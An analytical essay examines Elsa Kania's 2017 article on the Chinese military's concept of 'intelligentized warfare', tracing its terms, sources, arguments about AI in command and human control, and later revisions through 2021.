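# Elsa Kania's "China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare" and the Chinese military's idea of intelligentized warfare

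## The essay, its author and the military terms it uses

*China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* is a short essay that the analyst Elsa Kania published on 8 June 2017 in The Strategy Bridge, an online journal of strategy and military affairs. Kania argues that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, sees artificial intelligence as the start of a new stage in warfare and intends to gain an advantage from it. She adds that the PLA, whose senior commanders prefer to make decisions themselves, may rely on machines for command decisions more readily than the United States.

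Kania was then early in her career. In February 2017 she testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Commissioner James Talent introduced her as an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group and a Harvard graduate with a prize-winning thesis on the PLA's thinking about information warfare. By June she was also helping to found a research start-up. According to *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (Erickson, 2021), she had been a Boren Scholar in Beijing and has professional proficiency in Mandarin. Her Mandarin mattered because more than half of the essay's 31 endnotes cite Chinese-language newspapers, journals and websites. All of these sources were public, and Kania told the commission that she did not work from classified research.

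### The terms

The PLA serves the Communist Party of China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), and consists of an army, a navy, an air force, a rocket force and four smaller arms. The Party directs it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025) likens some of the CMC's functions to those of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the CMC commands the military, while the Joint Chiefs are advisers. In 2015 Xi began the largest reorganisation of the PLA since the 1950s, so several of the offices in Kania's essay were new when she wrote. After two of the CMC's generals came under investigation in January 2026, its only remaining members were Xi and one general, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*.

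A *revolution in military affairs* is a combined change in technology, concepts and organisation large enough to alter how wars are won. Kania's example comes from the late Cold War, when the United States had better information technology but Soviet theorists were the first to see how it would change war. They developed the concept of the "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors and long-range precision weapons form a single system. PLA writers often say "military revolution" (军事革命) instead. Western scholars have argued over whether the two phrases mean different things. In her notes, Kania takes no side and says the distinction matters less to the PLA.

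*Informatization* (信息化) is the PLA's programme to build information technology and networks into its forces and ways of fighting. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, explains that the PLA saw the threat it needed to meet in the American precision weapons of the 1991 Gulf War, and that it set itself a deadline of 2020 to complete the programme. In Kania's account, the work was far from finished in 2017. The PLA had put computers and data links into its weapons and platforms and had made gradual progress in connecting its command and surveillance systems, but it still hoped to fuse sensors across all the services.

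*Intelligentization* (智能化) is the stage the PLA expects next, in which AI becomes as central to war as information technology is now. "Intelligentized warfare" is war at that stage. For example, an informatized force can send a drone's video feed to a distant headquarters, where officers work out what it shows. In an intelligentized force, software would pick out what matters from hundreds of such feeds and propose a response, or perhaps choose one.

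Informatization and intelligentization are less separate than they sound. The essay's full title opens with three Chinese words, 数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化, meaning digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. Kania took the sequence from a 2015 journal article by Major General Wang Kebin, who had run the PLA's informatization department and used the words for three successive phases of China's "information revolution". For Wang, intelligentization completes that revolution. Kania reports this but also calls intelligentized warfare a stage beyond informatization that demands deeper changes. Both readings are possible. If Wang is right, much of what the PLA calls intelligentization may be better data processing under a new name.

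Kania deliberately chose the ugly English word "intelligentization". In a note to her written testimony of February 2017, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, she concedes that 智能化 could be translated as "smart". She preferred "intelligentization" because a recent article in *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used it, and because it keeps the parallel with "informatization". Both Chinese terms end in 化, which works like the English "-ization", so a reader of PLA texts sees at once that intelligentization is meant to follow informatization. "Smart warfare" would lose that connection and suggest clever gadgets, whereas the PLA means a change to the whole force. Usage had not settled in early 2017, and the testimony uses both "intelligentized" and "intelligencized", but it has settled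 since. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) uses "intelligentized" for the kind of warfare that, by its account, China expects the next revolution in military affairs to bring.

PLA interest in the subject owed much to the *Third Offset*, a US defence initiative that Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in 2014. It aimed to regain a lasting lead over China and Russia through AI, autonomous systems and other new technology. (The Second Offset had given the United States stealth aircraft and precision weapons.) Deputy Secretary Robert Work, in a remark that heads the Jamestown Foundation's collection of articles *China & the Third Offset*, warned that both rivals had battle networks "approaching parity with us". *Why China should Fear the U.S. Military's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), a commentary that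 Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School reposted, placed the initiative in a long line of Pentagon catchphrases and called it "long on ambition and short on details", but still advised Asian governments to pay attention. The Third Offset's best-known idea about AI was the "centaur", a pairing of human and machine in which each does what it does better. In the essay, Kania treats the centaur as the American position and compares the PLA's position with it.

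*Military-civil fusion* (军民融合), which Kania also translates as military-civil integration, is China's national policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian and military bodies. Chinese leaders had pursued this aim for decades, but Xi gave it higher priority, and in January 2017 the leadership set up a commission, chaired by him, to run it. The policy matters to the essay because companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, rather than the PLA, held much of China's AI talent and data. An early result was a research institute for "intelligent equipment", which a university and a private company founded in November 2016 with support from several PLA bodies. At the February hearing, Kania told the commissioners that software for a self-driving car can also drive a tank, and that one Chinese test range appeared to serve both kinds of vehicle. She qualified the point by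 saying that, from a Chinese company's point of view, the United States also practises a form of civil-military integration.

The *OODA loop* is the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster can repeatedly act before its opponent has made sense of the last move. PLA writers know the model well, and it explains why they care about AI in headquarters as much as in weapons, since a computer that shortens the orienting and deciding steps lets forces act sooner.

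The other term comes from the American debate on autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each action, *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when nobody takes part once it is running. An air-defence battery could work in any of these ways. The distinction is harder to apply to a staff officer who has two minutes to accept or reject a computer-generated plan. Kania's essay mentions only humans "in the loop", which leaves a gap in the argument, because a PLA that stopped requiring human approval for each action might still keep a supervisor with the power to intervene.

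### The testimony of February 2017

Much of the essay's material first appeared in Kania's written testimony to the commission on 23 February 2017. The testimony is far longer than the essay, at 27 pages with 170 notes, and over half of it covers the drones each service flew, the drones the industry was testing, and what they were for. The part on AI then reports progress in three areas.

One was drone swarms, large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves without anyone steering each one. In November 2016 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group and Tsinghua University presented a formation of nearly seventy small drones flying autonomously. In February 2017 an air show in Guangzhou featured a formation of 1,000. Kania expected the PLA to want swarms for attacks on American aircraft carriers, whose defences could run out of shots before the attacker ran out of cheap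 drones. The displays don't show that a swarm could find a warship that jams signals and shoots back.

The main evidence on missiles came from Wang Changqing, a missile designer at the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, who told reporters that its future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of artificial intelligence and automation". He said commanders would be able to steer them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them extra tasks in flight. Kania judged it "infeasible to verify these claims" for lack of credible technical detail. She still thought some initial progress was plausible, because Chinese engineers had been publishing on the subject since the early 2000s.

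The third area was command. In 2016, the CMC's Joint Staff Department had called for AI in the PLA's system for commanding joint operations. A team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defense Technology had already been working since 2006 on software to speed up planning and decisions. According to Chinese press reports, units received the team's system by December 2015, and one writer called it an "external brain" for commanders. Those reports came largely from admiring profiles of Liu. Kania found no detailed account of what the system did or how much AI it contained, though she took the work as a sign that the PLA might be on track.

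She attached similar warnings to the testimony as a whole. In a note on the first page, she warned that the accuracy of open sources is unknown and their coverage limited. She wrote that information on drones under development was often limited and dubious, and that there were probably others about which nothing had been made public. Near the end, she added that the PLA's progress in putting AI to military use was hard to verify. Speaking to the commissioners, she described the command projects as perhaps "relatively nascent". These cautions are a better guide to what she knew than her bolder statements, which refer to apparent "significant breakthroughs" in swarming and say that the PLA "may already have achieved considerable progress" in bringing AI into its command systems.

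The question that became central to the essay came up in the discussion afterwards, when the commission's vice chairman, Dennis Shea, asked whether the Chinese shared American ethical worries about letting machines choose targets. Kania replied that there was some debate in China, but that Chinese writers had recently taken up the idea of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves faster than human thought. She said it was "probably too early to say" whether the PLA would be more willing than the United States to take people out of the loop, though its interest in automating command suggested that it could be.

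Four months later, Kania built an essay for *The Strategy Bridge* around that possibility. The essay drops swarms and missiles, mentions unmanned platforms only in a list, and is mostly about headquarters and commanders. She published the swarm research in the Jamestown Foundation's newsletter *China Brief* in July 2017, and covered the whole field that November in a report, *Battlefield Singularity*.

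### Earlier work in English

Kania draws on earlier work, which she credits in her notes. She cites a 2014 study by Joe McReynolds and James Mulvenon for informatization, a 2011 article by Dennis Blasko for the PLA's maxim that "technology determines tactics", and a 2015 article by Dean Cheng for the PLA's war games. On the American side, she cites a 2014 paper by Robert Work and Shawn Brimley on war in an age of robots.

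The closest predecessor to Kania's essay is Peter Wood's article on Chinese views of the Third Offset, published in *China Brief* in October 2016. Wood found that Chinese publications discussed the subject widely and in differing tones. Two air force academics soberly noted that the plan would cost a great deal and that its technology would spread, while a professor at a PLA academy dismissed it as "Cold War thinking". Wood also found the word 智能化 in an article by missile-industry researchers, but he translated it as "more intelligent" and did not suggest that it named a stage of war. He called his article an "initial overview" and asked for a closer study of authoritative sources, which Kania's essay partly provides. Her contribution was to treat 智能化 as the name of a PLA programme and to ask what that programme would mean for command.

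### What PLA publications can show

Kania's sources differ greatly in authority. The *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the CMC, as the archive publisher East View notes, but it also carries signed opinion pieces by officers and academics. *China Military Science* is a professional journal. An article by the Joint Staff Department in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal, is more authoritative than either because a department of the high command signed it.

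Two years before the essay, Peter Mattis, then at the Jamestown Foundation, set out rules for handling such material in *Observations on PLA Studies* (Mattis 2015). He advises analysts to look at who wrote a text and where the author works. Books with an editorial committee usually count for more than books by a single named author, because the relevant PLA departments will have coordinated them. Most articles on tactics are "just opinions, not statements of PLA intentions", like those that officers in any modern military publish to argue with one another. PLA authors often fail to distinguish the equipment and doctrine they have from those they want. Some publications contain deliberate distortions, meant to rouse the public at home or deter an enemy.

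A careful reading of the Chinese press can show which ideas are in circulation, who is promoting them, and when a senior body adopts one. It cannot by itself establish that an idea has become policy or that a machine works, and reading more does not remove this limit. Erickson's *China's Army in 2025* found that Chinese reporting on the ground forces in 2025 was plentiful but left out unit designators and gave few officers' ranks. In the February 2024 testimony *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, a witness from CNAS, a Washington think tank, still described China's military uses of AI as "shrouded in secrecy".

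In War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, Mattis also asked analysts to tell readers which sources they chose and why. Kania does this briefly in the testimony. In the essay she hedges many individual claims but seldom ranks her sources, and phrases such as "PLA thinkers" can mean anything from a department of the high command to a single contributor. For instance, she writes that "certain PLA thinkers" foresee a battlefield singularity, but her endnote cites only one man, Chen Hanghui, writing on a military news site in March 2016.

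## What the essay argued in June 2017

Kania's essay in The Strategy Bridge begins with civilian science. Chinese researchers were by then publishing more papers on AI than Americans, and China ranked second in the world for AI patent applications. The government had recently announced a national project called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" and set up a national deep-learning laboratory. Kania concludes from this that the United States could not count on the kind of lead in AI that it had once held in stealth and precision weapons. The number of papers is a weak measure of their quality, as she later conceded. But her argument requires only rough parity, because the PLA's plans for AI matter if China is close to the front.

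### From networks to a military revolution

The essay's argument begins with Wang Kebin's sequence of digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. In Kania's reading, the last stage would let the PLA use the information its networks carried "at scale and at machine speed". For the near term, she had in mind the modest use of software to help intelligence staff get through their data. In *Battlefield Singularity*, her report of November 2017, Kania explained that such help was needed because informatization had given commanders more sensor data than they could process, which had become a "bottleneck".

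Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi went further, predicting that AI would change the PLA's units, equipment and ways of fighting so deeply that a "profound military revolution" would follow. Liu directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which guides military research, and the *PLA Daily* reported his views in March 2017, when he was a delegate to the National People's Congress. He warned: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In the fuller version that Kania quoted in November, Liu also used the phrase 弯道超车, overtaking on a bend. The PLA had fallen behind in the previous revolution, and the bend stands for a new one, when it would have a better chance to overtake its rivals.

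Liu's rank makes this good evidence that intelligentization had a senior sponsor. It is weaker evidence of what the PLA would do, since he was making a forecast and his job was to promote new technology.

### AlphaGo

Kania observes that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, took its ideas about AI from a Go match. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had thought such a win was years away.

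Kania's notes show how quickly PLA writers responded to the AlphaGo match. On 24 March 2016 Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led the PLA's work on computer war games, asked in the *PLA Daily* who would be the "big winner" in future warfare. On 2 April the editors of *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and "the intelligentization of military command and decision-making". The workshop considered what AlphaGo meant for headquarters rather than for drones or missiles. In January 2017 Yuan Yi discussed on a military news site whether AI would command future wars. Another commentary, which Kania quotes in the November report, compared the Go board to the battlefield and the player to a commander.

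PLA interest in intelligentization predated AlphaGo. Wang had published his three stages in 2015, and in January 2016 the *PLA Daily* ran an article by Pang Hongliang on the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution", which he based on the American Third Offset. The AlphaGo match gave officers who already held the idea a vivid example.

By August 2016, the high command had taken up the AlphaGo example. The Joint Staff Department called for AI in joint command in a *Qiushi* article about Xi's remarks on a visit to the joint operations command centre. In her February testimony, which gives more detail, Kania says the department itself cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of AI's potential in operational command, in working through plans and in supporting decisions. This is the best evidence in the essay, but the department's wording is cautious. Its term for supporting decisions, 辅助决策,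 means assisting a decision, which leaves a person to make it.

### Deep Green

Kania also describes PLA interest in Deep Green, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help commanders plan during a battle. Her evidence is a long lecture that Hu Xiaofeng gave in July 2016, and her testimony adds a technical paper that he co-wrote that December. She dates the project to the mid-2000s, which is slightly early. DARPA invited proposals in 2007 and awarded a first development contract in June 2008, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*.

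Colonel John Surdu, who managed the Deep Green project, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned a plan before anyone could carry it out. Staffs usually prepared only one or two courses of action, so an unexpected enemy move could leave a commander with no options. Surdu wanted staffs to prepare many more and to keep planning during the fighting. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes how he intended the project to work.

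An officer would sketch a course of action on a screen and explain it aloud, and a program called Commander's Associate would turn the sketch into a plan. The staff would enter options for the enemy, and a second program, Blitzkrieg, would play the options against one another. Where two forces met, older models would calculate a range of likely casualties. Blitzkrieg was supposed to produce outcomes that differed in kind, such as one side collapsing, one side breaking off and leaving the other to decide whether to pursue, or both withdrawing with heavy losses. It would continue the simulation from each outcome, building a branching set of possible futures.

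Once the battle began, a third program, Crystal Ball, would compare these futures with incoming reports and update the likelihood of each. It would drop those that had become very unlikely and alert the commander when a bad one was becoming likely or a decision was due. The staff would interact only with Commander's Associate, while the simulator and Crystal Ball ran in the background, according to a 2008 conference paper on the project by Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues.

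People would draw up the options and make the decisions. Surdu contrasted this with other research, in which computers proposed options for people to choose from. DARPA planned some small experiments in which software would vary the officers' plans, and it hoped that machines would eventually contribute their own options. But it acknowledged in its call for proposals that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action".

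This complicates Kania's use of the example. She suggests that the PLA might go beyond the American idea of the centaur, but Deep Green was itself a centaur. A PLA general's close study of it therefore shows that the PLA wanted better tools for commanders and gives little evidence of whether it wanted to replace them.

Kania also writes that a comparable capability "could be within the PLA's reach" in the foreseeable future. Published accounts of Deep Green from 2007 to 2009 mostly describe goals, and Surdu thought it would be a major hurdle to get software to understand a commander's plan from a sketch. A PLA system "comparable" to Deep Green might therefore be a working aid for commanders or another ambitious prototype.

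### Can a board game teach anything about war?

The name Deep Green recalled Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Paul Cohen, who led one of the project's research groups, described limits to the comparison in USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess*. He said that chess pieces stand still for long intervals and then move instantly, while units in battle move all the time. Unlike chess players, commanders also can't see the whole field.

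Cohen's objections apply equally to Go. Both players see every stone, the rules never change, and nobody disputes who has won. These features also made AlphaGo possible, because a program can play itself millions of times and each game is real Go. Nobody can practise war this way, because a simulated battle depends on its designers' guesses about the weapons, the weather and the enemy. PLA researchers knew this, and in the November report Kania notes their complaint that suitable operational data were hard to get. She adds that data about an opponent are harder to get than data about one's own side. She also reports a continuing belief that the "art of command" could not be automated, at least for the time being.

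Hidden information alone is a weaker objection than it seems. In January 2017, a program called Libratus beat four professional poker players without seeing their cards. In September 2017, three months after the essay, an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams by seven to one in a national war-gaming final held at the PLA's National Defense University. That result is more directly relevant to military planning than AlphaGo's, though the system was still playing by rules that people had written.

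I think AlphaGo supports only the limited claim that a computer may plan better than experts where somebody can simulate the problem faithfully. That may include parts of air defence or logistics, but probably not a campaign against an enemy who lies, improvises and changes his aims. The workshop and the Joint Staff Department had in mind the command of such a campaign.

### The battlefield singularity

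The essay then turns from AI's capabilities to its speed. On 18 March 2016, three days after the Lee Sedol match ended, Chen Hanghui published an article on how AI would change the "rules of the game". Kania cites him for the idea of a battlefield singularity, the point at which operational command would move too fast for humans to keep up. Machines would only have to be faster than a general, not wiser, for this to happen, and each side would have a reason to speed up because the other was doing so.

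Kania attributes the singularity to PLA thinkers but draws her own conclusion from it. She writes that the American emphasis on human intuition might suit the near future but prove infeasible in a war fought at machine speed, and that keeping a human in the loop may at some point become "a liability".

An invented example shows what she means. Suppose that a ship detects five missiles 30 km away, each approaching at 1 km per second. The crew has 30 seconds. If an officer needs 8 seconds to approve each interception, and takes them one at a time, the first three approvals come after 8, 16 and 24 seconds. The fourth would come after 32 seconds, when the missiles have already arrived, so two of the five go unanswered. (The example ignores the time an interceptor needs to reach its target, which would make matters worse.)

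Even here the human can stay involved. The officer could approve all five interceptions with one decision, or move from in the loop to on the loop and let the system fire unless he stops it. Navies had already automated much of their missile defence by 2017, as Kania notes in the November report. She also describes the singularity there in milder terms than in the essay, saying that commanders would no longer take part in each combat decision but would keep ultimate authority.

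The example also has little to do with the essay's main subject. Operational command means deciding where to send brigades, ships and aircraft over days or weeks, and it often allows hours for a decision. Deep Green's first target was to analyse a set of options in thirty minutes, and its most ambitious was to do so in three. A staff that cuts its planning from six hours to one gains a real advantage over a slower enemy, and its commander still has time to read the plan and reject it. Kania's "liability" would arise at this level only if the whole contest sped up until minutes decided it. Chen predicted this kind of acceleration, but the essay offers no evidence that it was happening.

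### Why the PLA might trust machines more

Kania's boldest claim is that the PLA's own habits could incline it to rely on AI "rather than human judgment". She reaches it in one dense paragraph, helped by some earlier remarks on military science. Taken apart, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The PLA concentrates authority at higher levels and is reluctant to delegate. Kania states this in the essay without a source.
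2. Information technology has made the habit worse, because senior officers can now bypass the levels below them and direct small units or even single weapons systems. The PLA calls this skip-echelon command (越级指挥). Kania cites a *PLA Daily* article on training from January 2007.
3. The practice can be a symptom of distrust and an immature bureaucracy. This is Kania's interpretation.
4. The PLA treats war as a science, relies heavily on simulation and war games, and holds that technology determines tactics. Here Kania relies on two Western specialists, Dean Cheng and Dennis Blasko.
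5. AI could therefore appeal to the PLA as a way to work around weaknesses in its personnel. This is Kania's inference.
6. In the long term, PLA leaders might rely more on AI than on human judgement. This is also her inference, and she words it as a possibility.

The PLA sources support one of the six steps, and the article behind that step was ten years old and predated Xi's reorganisation. In her November report, Kania added a PLA source for the fourth step, Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, who wanted big data and cloud computing to make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Li was asking for better information for commanders, which is a more modest aim than having a machine command.

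The inference to the last step is weak because "human judgment" could mean a captain's judgement or a general's. A general who distrusts his captains has good reason to want software that shows him what every company is doing and lets him direct each one, so that he can use more of his own judgement and less of theirs. Nothing in the first four steps suggests that he would distrust himself. Within five months Kania was making a related objection, that leaders who will not delegate to people may not want to delegate to machines either.

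She also writes that the PLA might exploit AI "without constraints due to concerns about keeping humans 'in the loop'", but cites no PLA text that rejects human control. Her reason, as the November report makes clearer, was that PLA writers had so far said little about the legal and ethical issues. That is weak evidence, and their silence was not total. Three days before the essay appeared, Zhu Qichao, who co-wrote an article on intelligentized warfare that Kania cites, wrote in *China Daily* about AlphaGo's latest victory, over China's top player, Ke Jie. In *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, Zhu (2017) asked how to deal with the security challenges that could follow if militaries used AI inappropriately. *China Daily* is an English-language paper with foreign readers, so the article may not reflect debate inside the PLA, but it shows that the question was already being raised.

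### Hedges and the Soviet comparison

Kania hedges most of this. She describes the PLA as being in "the early stages of speculation and experimentation", says that outsiders could not easily judge how sophisticated its command systems were, and expects it to pursue some forms of human-machine teaming as well. Nearly every sentence about the future contains "could" or "may". She does not hedge about what the PLA already believed, writing that it recognises the shift to intelligentized warfare "at the highest levels", a claim for which she relies mainly on Liu. By November she had softened this to "appears to recognize" and added that the PLA had no consensus on AI in war.

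The essay closes by comparing the PLA with the Soviet theorists of the reconnaissance-strike complex, whose history Kania takes from Dima Adamsky's 2010 book on military innovation. She suggests that the PLA could also be first with the ideas and that, unlike the Soviet Union, it has the technology it needs. The precedent is less encouraging for the PLA than it sounds, because Soviet officers had the concept first but the Soviet Union failed to build the technology it required. American forces showed what precision weapons could do, in the 1991 Gulf War.

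### What the essay leads one to expect

Kania did not set out formal predictions. Her argument nevertheless implies four things that later evidence could bear out or contradict.

1. The PLA will concentrate on command. If she is right, its orders, purchases and exercises should give a large place to software that helps headquarters plan and decide. If drones and target recognition take nearly all the money and effort, AlphaGo mattered less to the PLA than she thought.
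2. Its approach will diverge from the American one. As worded, this is almost impossible to refute, since no two militaries are identical. A fair test would look for a PLA concept or system with no close American counterpart, and would count heavy borrowing from the United States against her.
3. The PLA will insist less on human control. The best evidence would be doctrine or a fielded system that lets a machine act where American forces would require a person's approval. Articles that merely imagine such a system would add little to what Kania already had in 2017.
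4. The PLA will gain from China's civilian AI companies. Kania expected military-civil fusion to give it access to their advances, despite "continued bureaucratic obstacles". Signed agreements and joint laboratories would be weak support for this, and equipment in use with PLA units would be much stronger.

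## How the analysis was revised and taken up, 2017 to 2021

On 20 July 2017, six weeks after the essay appeared, the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set a goal of making China the world's "premier" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Most of the plan dealt with the civilian economy, but the State Council also wanted AI used in national defence. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania identifies three such uses, which are support for command decisions, "military deduction" (军事推演) and defence equipment. She takes "deduction" to mean planning, war games and simulation, so two of the three uses are headquarters work.

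That fits her emphasis on command only loosely, because the State Council does not command the PLA and its list of uses neither funded nor ordered any work. The military itself helped issue a related document in August, when the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, led by Liu Guozhi, and the Ministry of Science and Technology released a plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology.

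### What Xi told the 19th Party Congress

Kania and others cite Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party's 19th National Congress in October 2017 as the moment when he called for faster military intelligentization. However, Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, writes that nobody mentioned the concept at that congress, but that Xi used the word three times at the 2022 congress.

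Takagi is wrong about 2017. In the Chinese text, which CSIS prints beside the English, Xi tells the armed forces to 加快军事智能化发展, "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* also reports the call. The mistake may come from the English translation. The version that the USC US-China Institute hosts translates the phrase as "speed up development of intelligent military" and 信息化, informatization, as "IT application", so neither of the PLA's two key terms appears in the English passage on the armed forces.

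Xi adopted the word "intelligentization" four months after Kania's essay, whereas Takagi's version implies that he took it up as a priority five years after. The earlier date supports her claim that the PLA recognised the coming change "at the highest levels", for which she had relied mainly on Liu.

Still, Xi mentioned intelligentization in only one clause of a long sentence about training, readiness and joint operations. He did not define it or give it a deadline, though he set several for other goals. The PLA was to basically complete mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020, basically complete its modernization by 2035, and become a world-class force by mid-century.

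The government went further in its July 2019 defence white paper, the first in four years. In the 2015 white paper it had applied the term 智能化 to weapons, translated as "smart" in the English version. In 2019 it applied the term to war itself, saying that the beginnings of intelligentized war could be seen. A commentary by NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, singles this out as a new official judgement about the form war was taking.

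### What *Battlefield Singularity* changed

CNAS published Kania's longer report on 28 November 2017. She reused whole passages from the essay almost unchanged, including those on AlphaGo, Deep Green and skip-echelon command. She added qualifications around them, several in footnotes, that change what the argument can support.

Kania now drew on patents and technical papers as well as the Chinese press, and she had talked to PLA academics, including some from the National Defense University. They knew the idea of intelligentization, and some were beginning to teach it. But she found no agreed body of ideas about AI in war and no formal PLA strategy for it. She expected technical officers and commanders to see the subject differently. She also warned that the services might use the term to compete for resources, so a general who praises it may have that motive.

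The PLA still had no strategy for intelligentization four years later. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote that it had yet to adopt even a definition. By then Xi had told it to speed up intelligentization. Without a definition, each service has considerable freedom to decide what counts, and may include a drone programme that began ten years earlier.

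Kania also became more careful about civilian companies. In the essay she had described the huge datasets of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as an inherent advantage. In the report she repeats a forecast that China would hold 20% of the world's data by 2020 and 30% by 2030, but adds that the value of data depends on what it covers. Software can't learn to recognise a submarine on sonar from records of a billion online purchases. The companies' algorithms may also be hard to retrain for military work, and some firms may not want the PLA as a customer.

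Other civilian products transfer easily, and the report gives better evidence of this than the essay, which cited little more than a new research institute. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had held a licence to do business with the PLA since 2014. The PLA's former Shenyang Military Region had used a commercial machine-translation system, and the former General Armaments Department had used Hikvision's video technology to record and analyse training exercises. These examples give some support to Kania's expectation that the PLA would gain from civilian AI, though translating documents and filming exercises are modest gains. Hikvision is also a weak example of private-sector help, because a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group owned it.

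Another revision concerns the idea that AI could make up for weaknesses in the PLA's personnel. Kania points out that AI-enabled systems often need people with more training and skill. A force with too few capable officers may therefore struggle to use such systems, even if the shortage makes it eager to have them.

Kania now thought the PLA was unlikely to move towards "full" autonomy any time soon, partly because its leaders saw advantages in combining human and artificial intelligence. She cited Liu Guozhi, who expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine, an idea close to the American "centaur". She added that the PLA had so far mostly adapted its ideas on human-machine teaming from American writings, often without defining them clearly. This counts against the essay's expectation that the two militaries would diverge. Some support for that expectation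 comes from her judgement that the PLA was giving special attention to war games, simulation and command, although its list of projects broadly resembled the American one.

Kania kept her bolder claim, writing in the report's summary that the PLA may be "less adverse" than the United States to taking humans out of the loop. In the body, she writes that some in the PLA recognise that the speed of future war could require it. She concedes in a footnote that the PLA probably has no consensus on this and that its culture may discourage it. She found it noteworthy that PLA thinkers discussed the possibility openly.

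### Would a general who distrusts captains trust a machine?

The most damaging revision concerns the essay's own premise. In November Kania repeated her argument that a dislike of delegating could lead PLA leaders to rely on AI, but she added that the same leaders could instead be "reluctant to 'delegate' to AI-enabled systems" for fear of losing control.

The essay's boldest inference rested largely on the fact that the PLA is centralised. If a centralised army is about as likely to refuse machine decisions as to welcome them, that fact doesn't help predict which the PLA will do.

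The premise is more useful for a narrower question. Suppose a general in Beijing wants to control a missile brigade 1,500 km away. A program in his headquarters shows him every launcher, ranks the targets and sends out his choice, so he can do without the brigade commander's judgement. Now suppose the missiles carry software that picks a new target after launch. That software takes a decision away from him, much as a headstrong brigade commander would. A general who likes control should therefore want the headquarters program but be suspicious of the missile software.

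On this reading, centralisation makes the PLA more likely to invest in AI for command and less likely to let machines act without permission, which supports one of the essay's expectations and undermines another. The PLA's organisation in 2017 fits this reading. Kania notes that the CMC had taken direct control of space, cyber and electronic warfare through a new Strategic Support Force, and that it seemed to keep the missile force under similar control. Cyber and electronic warfare are among the areas where machine speed matters most, so the PLA's leaders had centralised control where they had the strongest reason to automate.

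A defender of the essay could reply that the speed of combat will eventually force the generals to delegate decisions, and that a program may then seem safer than a captain because it has no ambitions and can't defect. This is probably the best case for Kania's original view, but it now depends on combat accelerating as Chen Hanghui predicted, not on the PLA's command culture.

It also conflicts with her point that the Party may see some uses of AI as a threat to its authority. Kania gives the example of two chatbots, from Microsoft and a company called Turing Robot, that the internet company Tencent shut down in 2017 after they produced comments calling the Party "corrupt and incompetent". The PLA secures its officers' loyalty largely through political education, which does not work on software. Although a command system is very different from a public chatbot and is unlikely to be asked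 for political opinions, the PLA's leaders would still need some other reason to trust it with an important decision, such as years of testing.

### Kania's work from 2019 to 2021

Kania returned to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019 to testify on Chinese military innovation in AI, and described the PLA's fear of falling behind the United States as one of its main motives. She was also paying more attention to weapons by then. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found that Chinese systems advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on existing strengths in drones and missiles. This suggests gradual improvement under a new label at least as much as a revolution. She still found it difficult to judge how sophisticated the systems were.

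According to Erickson (2021), the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published Kania's most scholarly treatment of the subject, *Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs*, online on 12 May 2021. Kania kept the essay's thesis that the PLA's approach would probably differ from the American one, and gave similar reasons, namely strategic culture, organisation and operational needs. She was franker about the term "intelligentization", writing that it was hard to define precisely, that PLA authors used it in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways, and that her own understanding of it had changed since she first discussed it in February 2017.

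The article also corrected the essay's treatment of the battlefield singularity, for which Kania had cited only Chen, by adding information that the essay lacked. She identified Chen as a member of the Nanjing Army Command College and said that she did not regard Chen's article as official or entirely authoritative, though she believed that similar views recurred in more authoritative sources. She also noted that some Chinese military writers were more sceptical about AI.

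### What other researchers found

Masafumi Iida of NIDS surveyed the PLA's discussion in October 2020 and found that PLA writers foresaw unmanned systems doing most of the fighting, while people withdrew to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. The essay had not led readers to expect this division of labour. The PLA writers also thought AI would help people make these decisions, and that this "joint human-machine decision-making" (人机协同决策) would become the normal way to command.

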